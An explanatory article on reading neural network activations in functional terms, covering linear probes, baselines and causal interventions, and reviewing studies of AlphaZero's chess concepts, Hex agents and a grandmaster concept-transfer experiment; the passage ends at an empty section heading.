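# Reading neural networks in functional terms: evidence from chess, Othello and other probed models

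## What it means to read a network's activations

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple arithmetic steps. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens between input and output, often describe the intermediate numbers in terms of the task. For example, they might say that some numbers mark the squares that hold enemy pieces, or that others rise when the king is in danger. These are functional descriptions because they give the job that an internal state does.

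AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go, contains a neural network. In chess, the network receives a position as 7,616 numbers, transforms them through twenty layers, and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's result. Suppose that Black threatens checkmate and the network, playing White, puts most of its probability on the only move that stops it. Someone might say that the network has noticed the mate threat. That may be a fact about the numbers inside the network, or it may only be a way of talking about a good move, as when people say that a thermostat wants the room warmer.

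The remark makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the threat is decodable, meaning that someone could predict it from the network's activations. The second is that the network computed the threat rather than copying something already plain in the input. The third is that the network uses the threat, so that its choice of move depends on it.

### Layers, activations and training

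Each layer of a network takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The numbers each layer produces for a given input are the network's activations. They change with every position, while the weights stay the same. AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations at the end of each layer, 256 for each of the 64 squares (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*). Similarly, language models split text into short pieces called tokens and hold a separate list of activations for each token at each layer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains this for readers without a technical background.

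Training sets the network's weights, which start as random numbers. AlphaZero plays games against itself with the help of a search program, which tries out continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. Each training step shifts the weights slightly to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the results of the search and its forecast closer to the game's actual result. McGrath and colleagues ran a million such steps, each on 4,096 positions.

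Nothing in the training code refers to mate threats. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Training may well favour a middle layer that makes mate threats easy to pick out, because later layers could then produce better moves. But the programmers did not put that layer there, and they do not know in advance whether it exists or where.

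Anyone who has a network's weights can reproduce every multiplication, so secrecy is not what makes the network hard to understand. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) grant that one could write out a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but argue that this description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. A functional description has to add something that the arithmetic leaves out, and it has to make a claim that could be false.

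### Decoding a property with a probe

The standard tool is the probe, a small separate model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations without changing the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

To build a probe for mate threats, a researcher first needs a definition. McGrath and colleagues counted a position as containing a mate threat if the opponent, given the turn, could checkmate in one move. The researcher then runs the network on many positions, records the activations at one chosen layer, and labels each position yes or no. The probe learns its own weights from these pairs of activations and labels.

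A linear probe can only take a weighted sum. Imagine a layer with just two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The probe computes a score *s* and converts it into a probability *p* that the position contains a threat:

$$s = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A score above zero gives a probability above one half, which counts as "yes". Training starts with *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* all at zero, so every position gets a probability of 0.5. In the invented training positions below, threats go with a high *a*₁ and a low *a*₂, so training raises *w*₁ and lowers *w*₂ until the predictions fit the labels. Suppose it stops at *w*₁ = 2, *w*₂ = −1 and *b* = −1.

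| Position | Set | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | Mate threat? | Score *s* | Probability *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | training | 2.0 | 0.5 | yes | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| B | training | 1.5 | 1.0 | yes | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| C | training | 0.5 | 1.5 | no | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| D | training | 1.0 | 2.0 | no | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| E | test | 2.0 | 1.0 | yes | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| F | test | 1.0 | 1.5 | yes | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| G | test | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | −0.5 | 0.38 |
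| H | test | 1.0 | 2.5 | no | −1.5 | 0.18 |

For position A the sum is 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. The probe classifies all four training positions correctly, but this proves little because the procedure chose the weights to fit them. The relevant measure is accuracy on the held-out test data, which are positions not used in training. The probe is right about E, G and H and wrong about F, an accuracy of 75%.

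Guessing would get half of such an evenly divided set right. McGrath and colleagues therefore doubled the accuracy and subtracted one, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1; the toy probe scores 0.5. For properties that come in degrees, such as how mobile a side's pieces are, they reported the statistic *r*², which is 1 when the probe predicts every value exactly and 0 when it does no better than always predicting the average. Their real probes had 16,384 weights instead of the toy probe's two and were trained on up to 100,000 positions. A probe of that size can easily fit accidents of its training data, so they removed duplicate positions before dividing up the data and added a penalty that drives most of the probe's weights to zero.

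There are patterns that no weighted sum can detect. Suppose that a threat exists exactly when one of two activations is 1 and the other is 0. For the probe to output "yes" at (1, 0) and (0, 1), both *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* must be above zero. For it to output "no" at (0, 0), *b* must be below zero. Adding the first two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > −*b*, which is positive, so the probe must also output "yes" at (1, 1), where the correct output is "no". A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network with a hidden layer, can detect this pattern, for instance by computing the absolute difference between the two activations.

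A more powerful probe does some of the computation itself. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) reports that some researchers recommend simple probes, while others argue that only the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. The case for simple probes is strong in chess, because the board position determines whether there is a mate threat. A powerful enough probe could work out the answer from almost any record of where the pieces stand, and its success would reveal almost nothing about the network.

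### Computed or copied

Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The score can't be interpreted without a baseline, which is the score the same kind of probe gets where there is nothing of interest to find. If one chess position in ten contains a mate threat, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. For this reason, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positions with and without each yes-or-no property.

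The raw input is a stricter baseline. McGrath and colleagues found that a probe can predict how many pieces a player has from every layer of AlphaZero's network, at every stage of training. But a probe can also do this from the input alone, because the input lists the pieces and a weighted sum can count them. Decoding piece count perfectly from layer 20 therefore doesn't show that the network computed it.

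Mate threats are different, because probe accuracy for them rises throughout AlphaZero's network. In practice, to say that a network computed a property is to say that a linear probe fails or does poorly on the input and does well on some later layer, and mate threats fit that description. Layers change the form of the information, so that a simple operation can extract what previously took a long calculation. They never add information about the position. A theorem called the data processing inequality rules that out, and the rules of chess already determine from the board alone whether a mate threat exists. Alain and Bengio illustrate the change of form by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw computer code of an image file. The code holds more information than the picture, but only the picture would warn a person in time.

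Comparison with the input can still overstate what a network has learned. Alain and Bengio trained probes to recognise handwritten digits from the layers of an untrained image network, whose weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the pixels passed through those layers. Mixing numbers at random and setting the negative results to zero gives a probe a more varied set of features, some of which will be useful by chance. An untrained copy of the same network is therefore a better baseline than the input for testing whether training taught the network something. Many studies also train a probe on meaningless labels to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising.

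### Used or merely present

A property can pass all these tests without affecting the network's output. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A clever enough apparatus could reconstruct the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the information they carry.

Networks do hold unused information of this sort. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of some property, so knowing the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting network. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probe results as a source of hypotheses that need causal testing.

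In such a test, called an intervention, researchers change activations while the network runs and see whether the output changes as the functional description predicts. In the toy example, position E has activations (2.0, 1.0) and a score of 2. Replacing them with (0.4, 1.8) moves the pair along the direction defined by the probe's weights and changes the score to −2, which indicates a position without a threat. The remaining layers then run on the altered activations. If the two activations function as described, moves whose only merit is to prevent mate should become less probable, and the rest of the network's play should stay much the same. If nothing changes, the probe may have found information that the network doesn't use.

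Changing the board instead of the activations would be a blunter test, because removing one property of a position can unavoidably change others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move without exposing its own king to check. Editing activations avoids this problem, but they point out that an edit may produce a combination of activations that never arises in normal play, and the later layers may then compute nonsense. A collapse in playing strength would therefore be weak evidence for any particular description. A specific change predicted in advance would be better evidence, because it is much less likely to happen by accident.

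Activation patching keeps the values realistic by replacing some activations with those from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum sentence, replace one layer's activations with the saved ones, and check whether "Paris" has become more likely relative to "Rome". Repeating this for each layer shows where the landmark's identity affects the output. Setting the activations to zero, an older technique called ablation, would also disturb the output, but it would remove all the information they carry, including the fact that the sentence is in English. Patching isolates the effect of what differs between the two inputs, so it misses components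 that depend only on what the inputs have in common. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss any component that makes the answer a country.

In chess, a researcher could use two positions that differ by a single pawn, which determines whether there is a mate threat. Copying activations from the position with the threat into a run on the position without it tests whether they are enough to produce the defensive move. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether they are necessary for that move. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two results can differ. If two parts of the network both represent the threat and either is enough to produce the move, overwriting one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that it played no role.

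Several studies of game-playing networks pair probes with interventions. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, decoded the board from a model trained only on the text of games, then edited the model's internal board to check the reading. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, combined a probe for a future move with tests of which activations the output depended on. Philosophers who write about representation have further requirements, including that the internal state can be wrong.

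### Why researchers favour board games

All of this requires correctly labeled inputs, which are easy to produce in chess. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) recommends the game as a simple, deterministic domain in which the exact state of the world is known. A short program can work out what is on every square after any list of legal moves.

Concepts can be defined just as exactly. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) define a property of the board as a function that takes a board and returns 0 or 1. "There is a knight on f3" is one such function, and there are 768 of this kind, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. They contrast this with ordinary language, where nobody has a list of the features that a good analysis should recover. It is also easier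 to tell whether their models are merely copying from the input, since the input consists of moves and never shows the board. Othello also has far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

Chess has another advantage because programmers have spent decades turning human ideas about the game into code. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and mate threats. A computer could then label every position without a chess player's help.

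The code determines the label, but the label may not capture the human idea or an idea that would be useful to a network. Whether the opponent has a mate in one is a matter of fact, while Stockfish's score for "threats" combines such facts with its designers' estimates of how much each threat is worth. When a linear probe predicts that score poorly, the threats may be missing from the activations, they may be present in a form that no weighted sum can recover, or AlphaZero may have learned different values for them.

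## AlphaZero: probing for human chess concepts

Most networks in which researchers have found human concepts were trained on human material. Image classifiers train on photographs that people have sorted into categories, and language models train on text that people wrote, so both could pick up human concepts from their data. AlphaZero trained only on games against itself, and nothing in its training rewarded playing like a person. If its activations still line up with ideas from chess books, a likely reason is that those ideas help to win games. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for such a match.

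The researchers studied AlphaZero's neural network without its search program. The search normally revises the network's move probabilities before AlphaZero plays, so the move the network rates most probable isn't always the one the full system would choose.

### Concepts as functions of the position

In this study, a concept is any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. A function that checks whether the player to move has both bishops returns 1 or 0. Stockfish's mobility function returns a graded score comparing how freely each side's pieces can move, and Stockfish's total score rates the whole position. The researchers also defined some concepts themselves, such as mate threats.

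The twenty layers of the network are residual blocks, which means that each adds a correction to the activations it receives instead of replacing them. If **z**<sub>*d*</sub> stands for the 16,384 activations after block *d*, then

$$\mathbf{z}_{d+1} = \mathbf{z}_d + f_d(\mathbf{z}_d)$$

where *f*<sub>*d*</sub> consists of two convolutions, operations that compute new numbers for each square from the numbers of the squares around it. Relating distant pieces therefore takes several blocks. Whatever one block has computed also stays in the activations unless a later block changes it.

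For each concept *c*, each block and each of a series of snapshots taken during training, McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe *g*. They chose its weights **w** to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(g_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{z}_d^{(i)})-c(\mathbf{z}_0^{(i)})\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term is the average squared error over *N* training positions, where **z**<sub>0</sub> is the network's input. The second is the penalty that keeps most weights at zero. With λ = 0.01, a weight of 0.1 adds 0.001 to the penalty, so if it lowers the error by only 0.0005, including it increases the total. The researchers chose the λ that gave the best predictions on positions outside the training set.

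The positions came from 100,000 human games in ChessBase, a large commercial archive. The researchers set aside 30,000 positions for choosing the penalty and another 30,000 for the final test. For the rarest yes-or-no concept, using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions reduced the training set from 100,000 to 50,363. The network had learned from its own games, so the probes measure how it processes positions typical of human play rather than the positions it trained on.

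### What the network learns, when and where

McGrath and colleagues plotted each concept's test scores as a surface, with training steps along one axis and depth in the network along the other. They call these what-when-where plots. The scores for the raw input (depth zero) and the untrained network (step zero) serve as controls. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere.

Many of the plots have the same shape. Scores are low near the network's input throughout training, and low at every depth until around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through. After that, they climb steeply over the first ten or so blocks and level off. By the end of training, a probe that takes a weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations from about block 10 onward can account for more than three quarters of the variation (*r*² > 0.75) in Stockfish's total score, an evaluation that human programmers designed.

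McGrath and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the levelling off. The later blocks may mostly be choosing a move, or they may be computing features that are not on the list of concepts. Mate threats are an exception, since their score rises all the way through the network. Finding out whether the opponent could mate in one means trying a move and checking that the king has no escape, which may take more steps than counting pieces. The researchers suggest that some one-move planning is "arguably encoded" in the network, although it might also recognise many mate threats from familiar arrangements of pieces around a king.

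DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the same network. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), Hammersborg and Strümke repeated it on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's published design. They chose networks with nearly the same architecture and probed for eight concepts at twelve stages of training, with random labels as a control. Their plots closely resemble the originals, so the results are unlikely to depend on a quirk of DeepMind's training run. Their earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), applied the method to small variants of chess. No archive of human games exists for these variants, so they took the positions for the probes from self-play.

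*Playing Dumb* (2026) applies the same method to Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen skill level. The paper varies the skill level while keeping the weights fixed, and tracks how well linear probes can decode 172 yes-or-no concepts.

### Concepts that fade in the late layers

Some concepts become easier to decode up to the middle of the network and then harder. In networks trained for more than about 100,000 steps, this happens to Stockfish's scores for material (the total value of the pieces), imbalance (a correction for particular combinations of pieces) and threats. Each block adds to what it receives, so information does not fade by itself. The later blocks must have changed the activations in a way that makes these scores harder for the probe to decode.

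Once the network has formed an overall evaluation, the later blocks may no longer need a separate material count and can reuse the activations that held it to choose a move. As with any low score, the count may also be in a form that a linear probe misses, or AlphaZero's values may differ from Stockfish's. McGrath and colleagues observe that the match with Stockfish's threats score first improves and then declines as AlphaZero gets stronger. Different values would explain a decline over training better than a decline with depth, because the middle blocks of the same network still match Stockfish more closely.

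In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a different kind of network, a transformer (the architecture used for language models) that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed it for six strategic themes, such as control of the centre, using positions that experts had labelled. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the deeper layers drift toward "alien representations", but the results are equally consistent with the late layers merely dropping information that they no longer need.

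Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Their most accurate probes were 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on Chess960 than on standard chess, depending on the theme. Lomasov and colleagues infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the probes were also trained on standard positions, so some of the drop may come from the probes rather than the network. New probes trained only on Chess960 did no better overall, but this is weak evidence about the network because only 240 labelled positions were available for training.

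### The positions where the probe was most wrong

We can also learn about a network from a probe's errors. McGrath and colleagues trained a probe to predict Stockfish's total score from block 10 of the fully trained network, then examined the test positions with the largest 0.05% of squared errors, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

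Such an error could arise during a queen trade. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen and White can recapture. White is behind by a queen, worth about nine pawns, so a simple evaluation based on the pieces on the board gives roughly −9. After the recapture, both queens are gone and material is level. If the activations already reflect the recapture, the probe will predict a value near 0, and its error will be about nine pawns in White's favour.

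Stockfish can score such a position −9 because its search continues until the exchange is over, so its evaluation doesn't need to account for the recapture. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the moves that follow. McGrath and colleagues hypothesise that the network therefore encodes "some minimal form of look ahead".

Twelve out of twelve is unlikely to be a coincidence, because players in serious games rarely leave a queen to be taken except in an exchange. Still, the researchers found the pattern by inspecting the errors afterwards. A stronger test would collect every position with a capturable queen and check whether the probe errs in the same direction. Even if it does, the network might not represent the capture as a future move, because it could produce these errors with a feature that marks an attacked queen when it is the opponent's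 turn. Jenner and colleagues later used interventions to look for representations of future moves in Leela Chess Zero.

### Relating the concepts to AlphaZero's evaluation

The probes connect activations to concepts, but they leave open whether the concepts have anything to do with the network's output. McGrath and colleagues approached this by predicting the network's forecast of the game's result, *v*, from the concepts themselves:

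$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} + b)$$

Here **c** is a list of concept values for a position, and tanh squeezes the weighted sum into the range from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. If each extra rook has a weight of 1, being one rook ahead gives a forecast of 0.76 and being two ahead gives 0.96. The second rook adds less to the forecast because the game is already nearly won.

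The researchers first used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They divided each fitted weight by the pawn's weight to get each piece's value in pawns. By 128,000 steps, these values had come close to the ones beginners learn (about three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen), although AlphaZero had not been given any piece values.

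The next analysis used six of Stockfish's broader scores. The weights for material and space (how much territory a side controls) were the first to differ clearly from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps but became important only from about 32,000, when probes also began to decode them from the activations. The weight for imbalance rose briefly, then fell to almost zero. Probes can decode imbalance from early blocks but not from the last one, so the network appears to compute something close to it without using it directly in the evaluation. Probing only the early blocks might have led a researcher to conclude that AlphaZero judges positions partly by imbalance.

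The two methods agree on the other five concepts, which is encouraging, but the regression doesn't use the network's activations. Two engines that gave positions the same evaluations would get the same regression weights, no matter how different they were internally.

### Comparison with the history of human openings

If AlphaZero arrived at human concepts by itself, it might also have gone through the stages by which people came to understand chess. McGrath and colleagues tested this on opening moves. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network gives them about equal probability. The entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread, is then 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy had fallen to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves.

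Human play developed in the opposite direction. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy of White's first move was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves. The two histories are not quite comparable, because the human archive mostly records expert games, while AlphaZero's record includes weak play from early in training.

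AlphaZero's opening play also differs between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. The researchers trained the system four times from different random starting weights. Two of the resulting networks assigned about 90% probability to one reply, and the remaining two assigned nearly as much to the other.

The timing of AlphaZero's progress fits the probe results better. It gave opening moves almost equal probability for the first 25,000 training steps. By 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four popular replies to the king's pawn opening had risen from one fifth to four fifths. Kramnik, who had not yet seen the other results, studied games between versions from different stages of training. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude understanding of material, that the version at 32,000 had a solid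 one, and that later versions improved mainly in king safety. This is roughly the order in which the concepts gained weight in the regression on AlphaZero's evaluation.

### What the probes leave open

The study sets no score at which a concept counts as represented. An *r*² of 0.75 is high, but the method gives no basis for deciding whether 0.6 would have been enough. Comparisons are easier to defend because they don't depend on a threshold. For example, a concept is far more decodable at block 10 than in the input, and after training than before.

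A probe can also score well by detecting a different concept that often occurs with the intended one. Suppose the enemy queen stands next to the king in 85% of positions with a mate threat and in 25% of those without one. A probe that detected only whether the queen was next to the king would then be right about mate threats 80% of the time on a balanced test set, a score of 0.6 on the scale that puts guessing at zero. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this problem of confounders. The controls do not remove it, because training could also have made the simpler property easier to decode.

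Low scores are ambiguous too. Several pawn concepts never became easy to predict, but the penalty on weights suits concepts that depend on a few activations, so the probe may miss one that the network spreads over thousands. The network may also have important features for which nobody wrote a function. To look for these, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. It approximates the activations of each block as sums of recurring patterns, in this case 36. Some of the patterns made sense to the researchers, but most of those in the later blocks remain unexplained. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players did not have.

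McGrath and colleagues describe their findings as correlations. They did not edit the activations to see whether the network's moves or forecasts changed. The study therefore gives good evidence that training made human concepts decodable, but much weaker evidence that the network uses them.

### Testing for use in the game of Hex

Research on another game, Hex, went further. In Hex, two players take turns claiming cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite sides. The simplest of the patterns that players learn to recognise is the bridge, two pieces separated by two empty cells, either of which would connect them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other, so the connection is safe.

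In *Evaluation beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) examined four AlphaZero agents of different sizes that another researcher had trained to play Hex. They trained linear probes for nine concepts, with about 2,000 training examples each. They also ran behavioural tests, giving an agent positions that call for a particular concept and recording its moves.

Lovering and colleagues built positions that the agent could win only by playing the move that the concept requires. They did this because AlphaZero's training rewards all wins equally, however long they take, so an agent that is certain to win has no reason to finish quickly. From one position where it was certain to win, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Ignoring a bridge in such a position would not show that the agent lacked the concept.

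As training went on, the agents more often passed tests of seven concepts that help a player connect or block an opponent's connection. Probe accuracy rose as the agents became stronger. The search found the right moves before the concepts could be decoded from the network, which makes sense because the network is trained to imitate the search. Probes for long-term concepts worked best in the middle layers, while probes for concepts about finishing the game worked best in the last layers. Mate threats in chess also become most decodable late in the network.

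These tests examine behaviour, which the chess probes could not do, but they don't show that the activations the probe identifies produce the move. An agent could carry information about bridges in one set of activations and use another set to choose its reply.

The other two concepts concern empty cells that are not worth playing. A dead cell cannot affect the result whoever fills it, and captured cells effectively belong to one player, who can answer any move the opponent makes there. An agent passed a test if it avoided such cells for the rest of a game against itself. Fully trained agents still played useless moves in about a quarter of the tests, and Lovering and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero does not fully use these concepts. However, the failures may be weaker evidence than they seem, because a wasted move cannot change the result of a game that is already decided, so the agents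 had no incentive to avoid it.

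## AlphaZero: finding concepts that chess players did not have

Linear probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. AlphaZero plays far better than any person, so some of what its network computes may not correspond to anything in chess books. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The work first circulated as a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

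Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector **v** with one weight for each activation in a layer. The weighted sum **v** · **z** measures how strongly a position with activations **z** shows the concept. Fitting a linear probe to labels produces the same kind of vector, but they had no labels, so they used AlphaZero's preferences between lines of play instead.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

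The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack. They ran the network on 17,184 positions from each set of games and stacked each layer's activations into a matrix, with one row per position. They computed each matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which its rows vary. For example, if a third activation always equals the sum of the first two, the three columns have a rank of only 2.

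At layer 19, the last of the main blocks, the rank was 7,857 for grandmaster games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, out of a possible 16,384. At layer 23, which is in the part that chooses moves, the ranks were 6,544 and 6,771. In the raw input, the grandmaster games had the slightly higher rank, 730 against 728. Schut and colleagues conclude that the extra directions in AlphaZero's games don't come from more varied boards, although the rank of the input is a crude measure of variety because it ignores how pieces combine.

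The ranks show that some activation patterns from AlphaZero's games are not weighted sums of the human ones in the sample. Grandmasters may still have the corresponding ideas. Both sets of positions went through AlphaZero's network, and an extra direction could reflect an unusual arrangement of pieces that any strong player would handle correctly. The comparison is more useful for deciding which layers to search, and the researchers chose layers 19 and 23. Late layers are also a sensible choice because Lomasov and colleagues found human concepts harder to decode from the deep layers of a different chess network.

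### Turning a preference into a vector

Schut and colleagues selected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network preferred different moves, to favour advanced ideas. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength in chess. A player with a 75-point advantage can expect to score about 61% of the available points.

From each position, AlphaZero's search explores a tree of continuations and picks one line as best. Worse lines are other paths through the tree that have a lower estimated value or that the search visited less often. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

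Suppose the better line works by building something up, such as the activity of White's pieces. Its positions should then show more of that quality than the worse line's positions at the same depth. With **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ for the activations after *t* moves of the better and the worse line, the method solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

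The optimisation minimises the sum of the absolute weights, which keeps most weights at zero, as the penalty on AlphaZero's probes does. If the better line works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. For concepts that matter only to the side choosing the plan, the researchers use every second position.

As printed, the problem has a trivial solution: a vector of zeros, which satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible sum. A working version needs a margin, such as requiring the better line to score at least 1 higher. The following table gives the better line's activations minus the worse line's for an invented layer with three activations.

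| Moves played | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The vector (1, 0, 0) fails because it gives −1 after the second move. The vector (1, 0, 1) passes because it gives 1 every time, but its weights add up to 2. The vector (0, 1, 0) also passes, giving 1, 1 and 2, and its weights add up to 1. No smaller sum is possible, so the optimisation returns this vector. The candidate concept is whatever the second activation measures.

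Many vectors fit a single contrast, so the researchers added worse lines that branch off after the first move, the second move and so on, each with its own inequalities. But a vector at layer 19 has 16,384 adjustable weights, and one search tree yields far fewer inequalities. Some vector will therefore almost always fit, whether or not any concept lies behind AlphaZero's choice, so evidence for a concept has to come from other positions.

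### Filtering the candidates

For each vector, Schut and colleagues looked for prototypes, which are positions where the same inequalities hold between AlphaZero's better and worse lines. They called a concept teachable if a weaker network could learn from some of its prototypes how to play the others. The student was the latest training snapshot whose top move matched the full network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the full network's move probabilities on one set of prototypes, then counted how often the two networks chose the same move on another set. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

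Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less, so copying a stronger player doesn't explain the whole gain. However, the students trained on prototypes also improved more on the random positions than the other students did, so some of the benefit was general. Prototypes may be better training positions, perhaps because finding the right move matters more in them.

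The second filter was for novelty. It measures how well weighted sums of the main directions in each set of games can reproduce the concept vector:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\|\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i^{h}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

The **u**ᵢʰ are directions from the human games and the **u**ᵢᵃ are directions from AlphaZero's. A positive score means AlphaZero's directions leave a smaller error than the human ones. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

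A plan that players understand but seldom get to use could also pass the novelty test, because the score compares games rather than what players know. Schut and colleagues accept that whether an idea is new to a person is partly subjective, since a new idea may combine familiar ones such as sacrifices and long-term weaknesses.

### Four grandmasters

The participants were four of the world's leading grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, they were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had previously studied AlphaZero's play with McGrath and colleagues, so at least one participant already knew its style.

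Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The paper's count of 36 to 48 puzzles per player includes the first set twice, so each player saw between 24 and 31 different positions.

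| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four players improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but results that vary this much can't have so small an error. If players solved whole numbers of puzzles, the smallest standard error consistent with these results is about 0.32. The average gain is more than twice that minimum, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the paper.

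In one puzzle, White has to develop a bishop, and the grandmaster chose e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreats to e3. This reaches the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points for six. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better after this sacrifice, which would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

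In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" and the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces, but concede that the link between the two puzzles is not obvious. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Elsewhere, players described AlphaZero's ideas as "something new" and "hard to spot", even after seeing the solutions.

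### Did the players learn the concepts?

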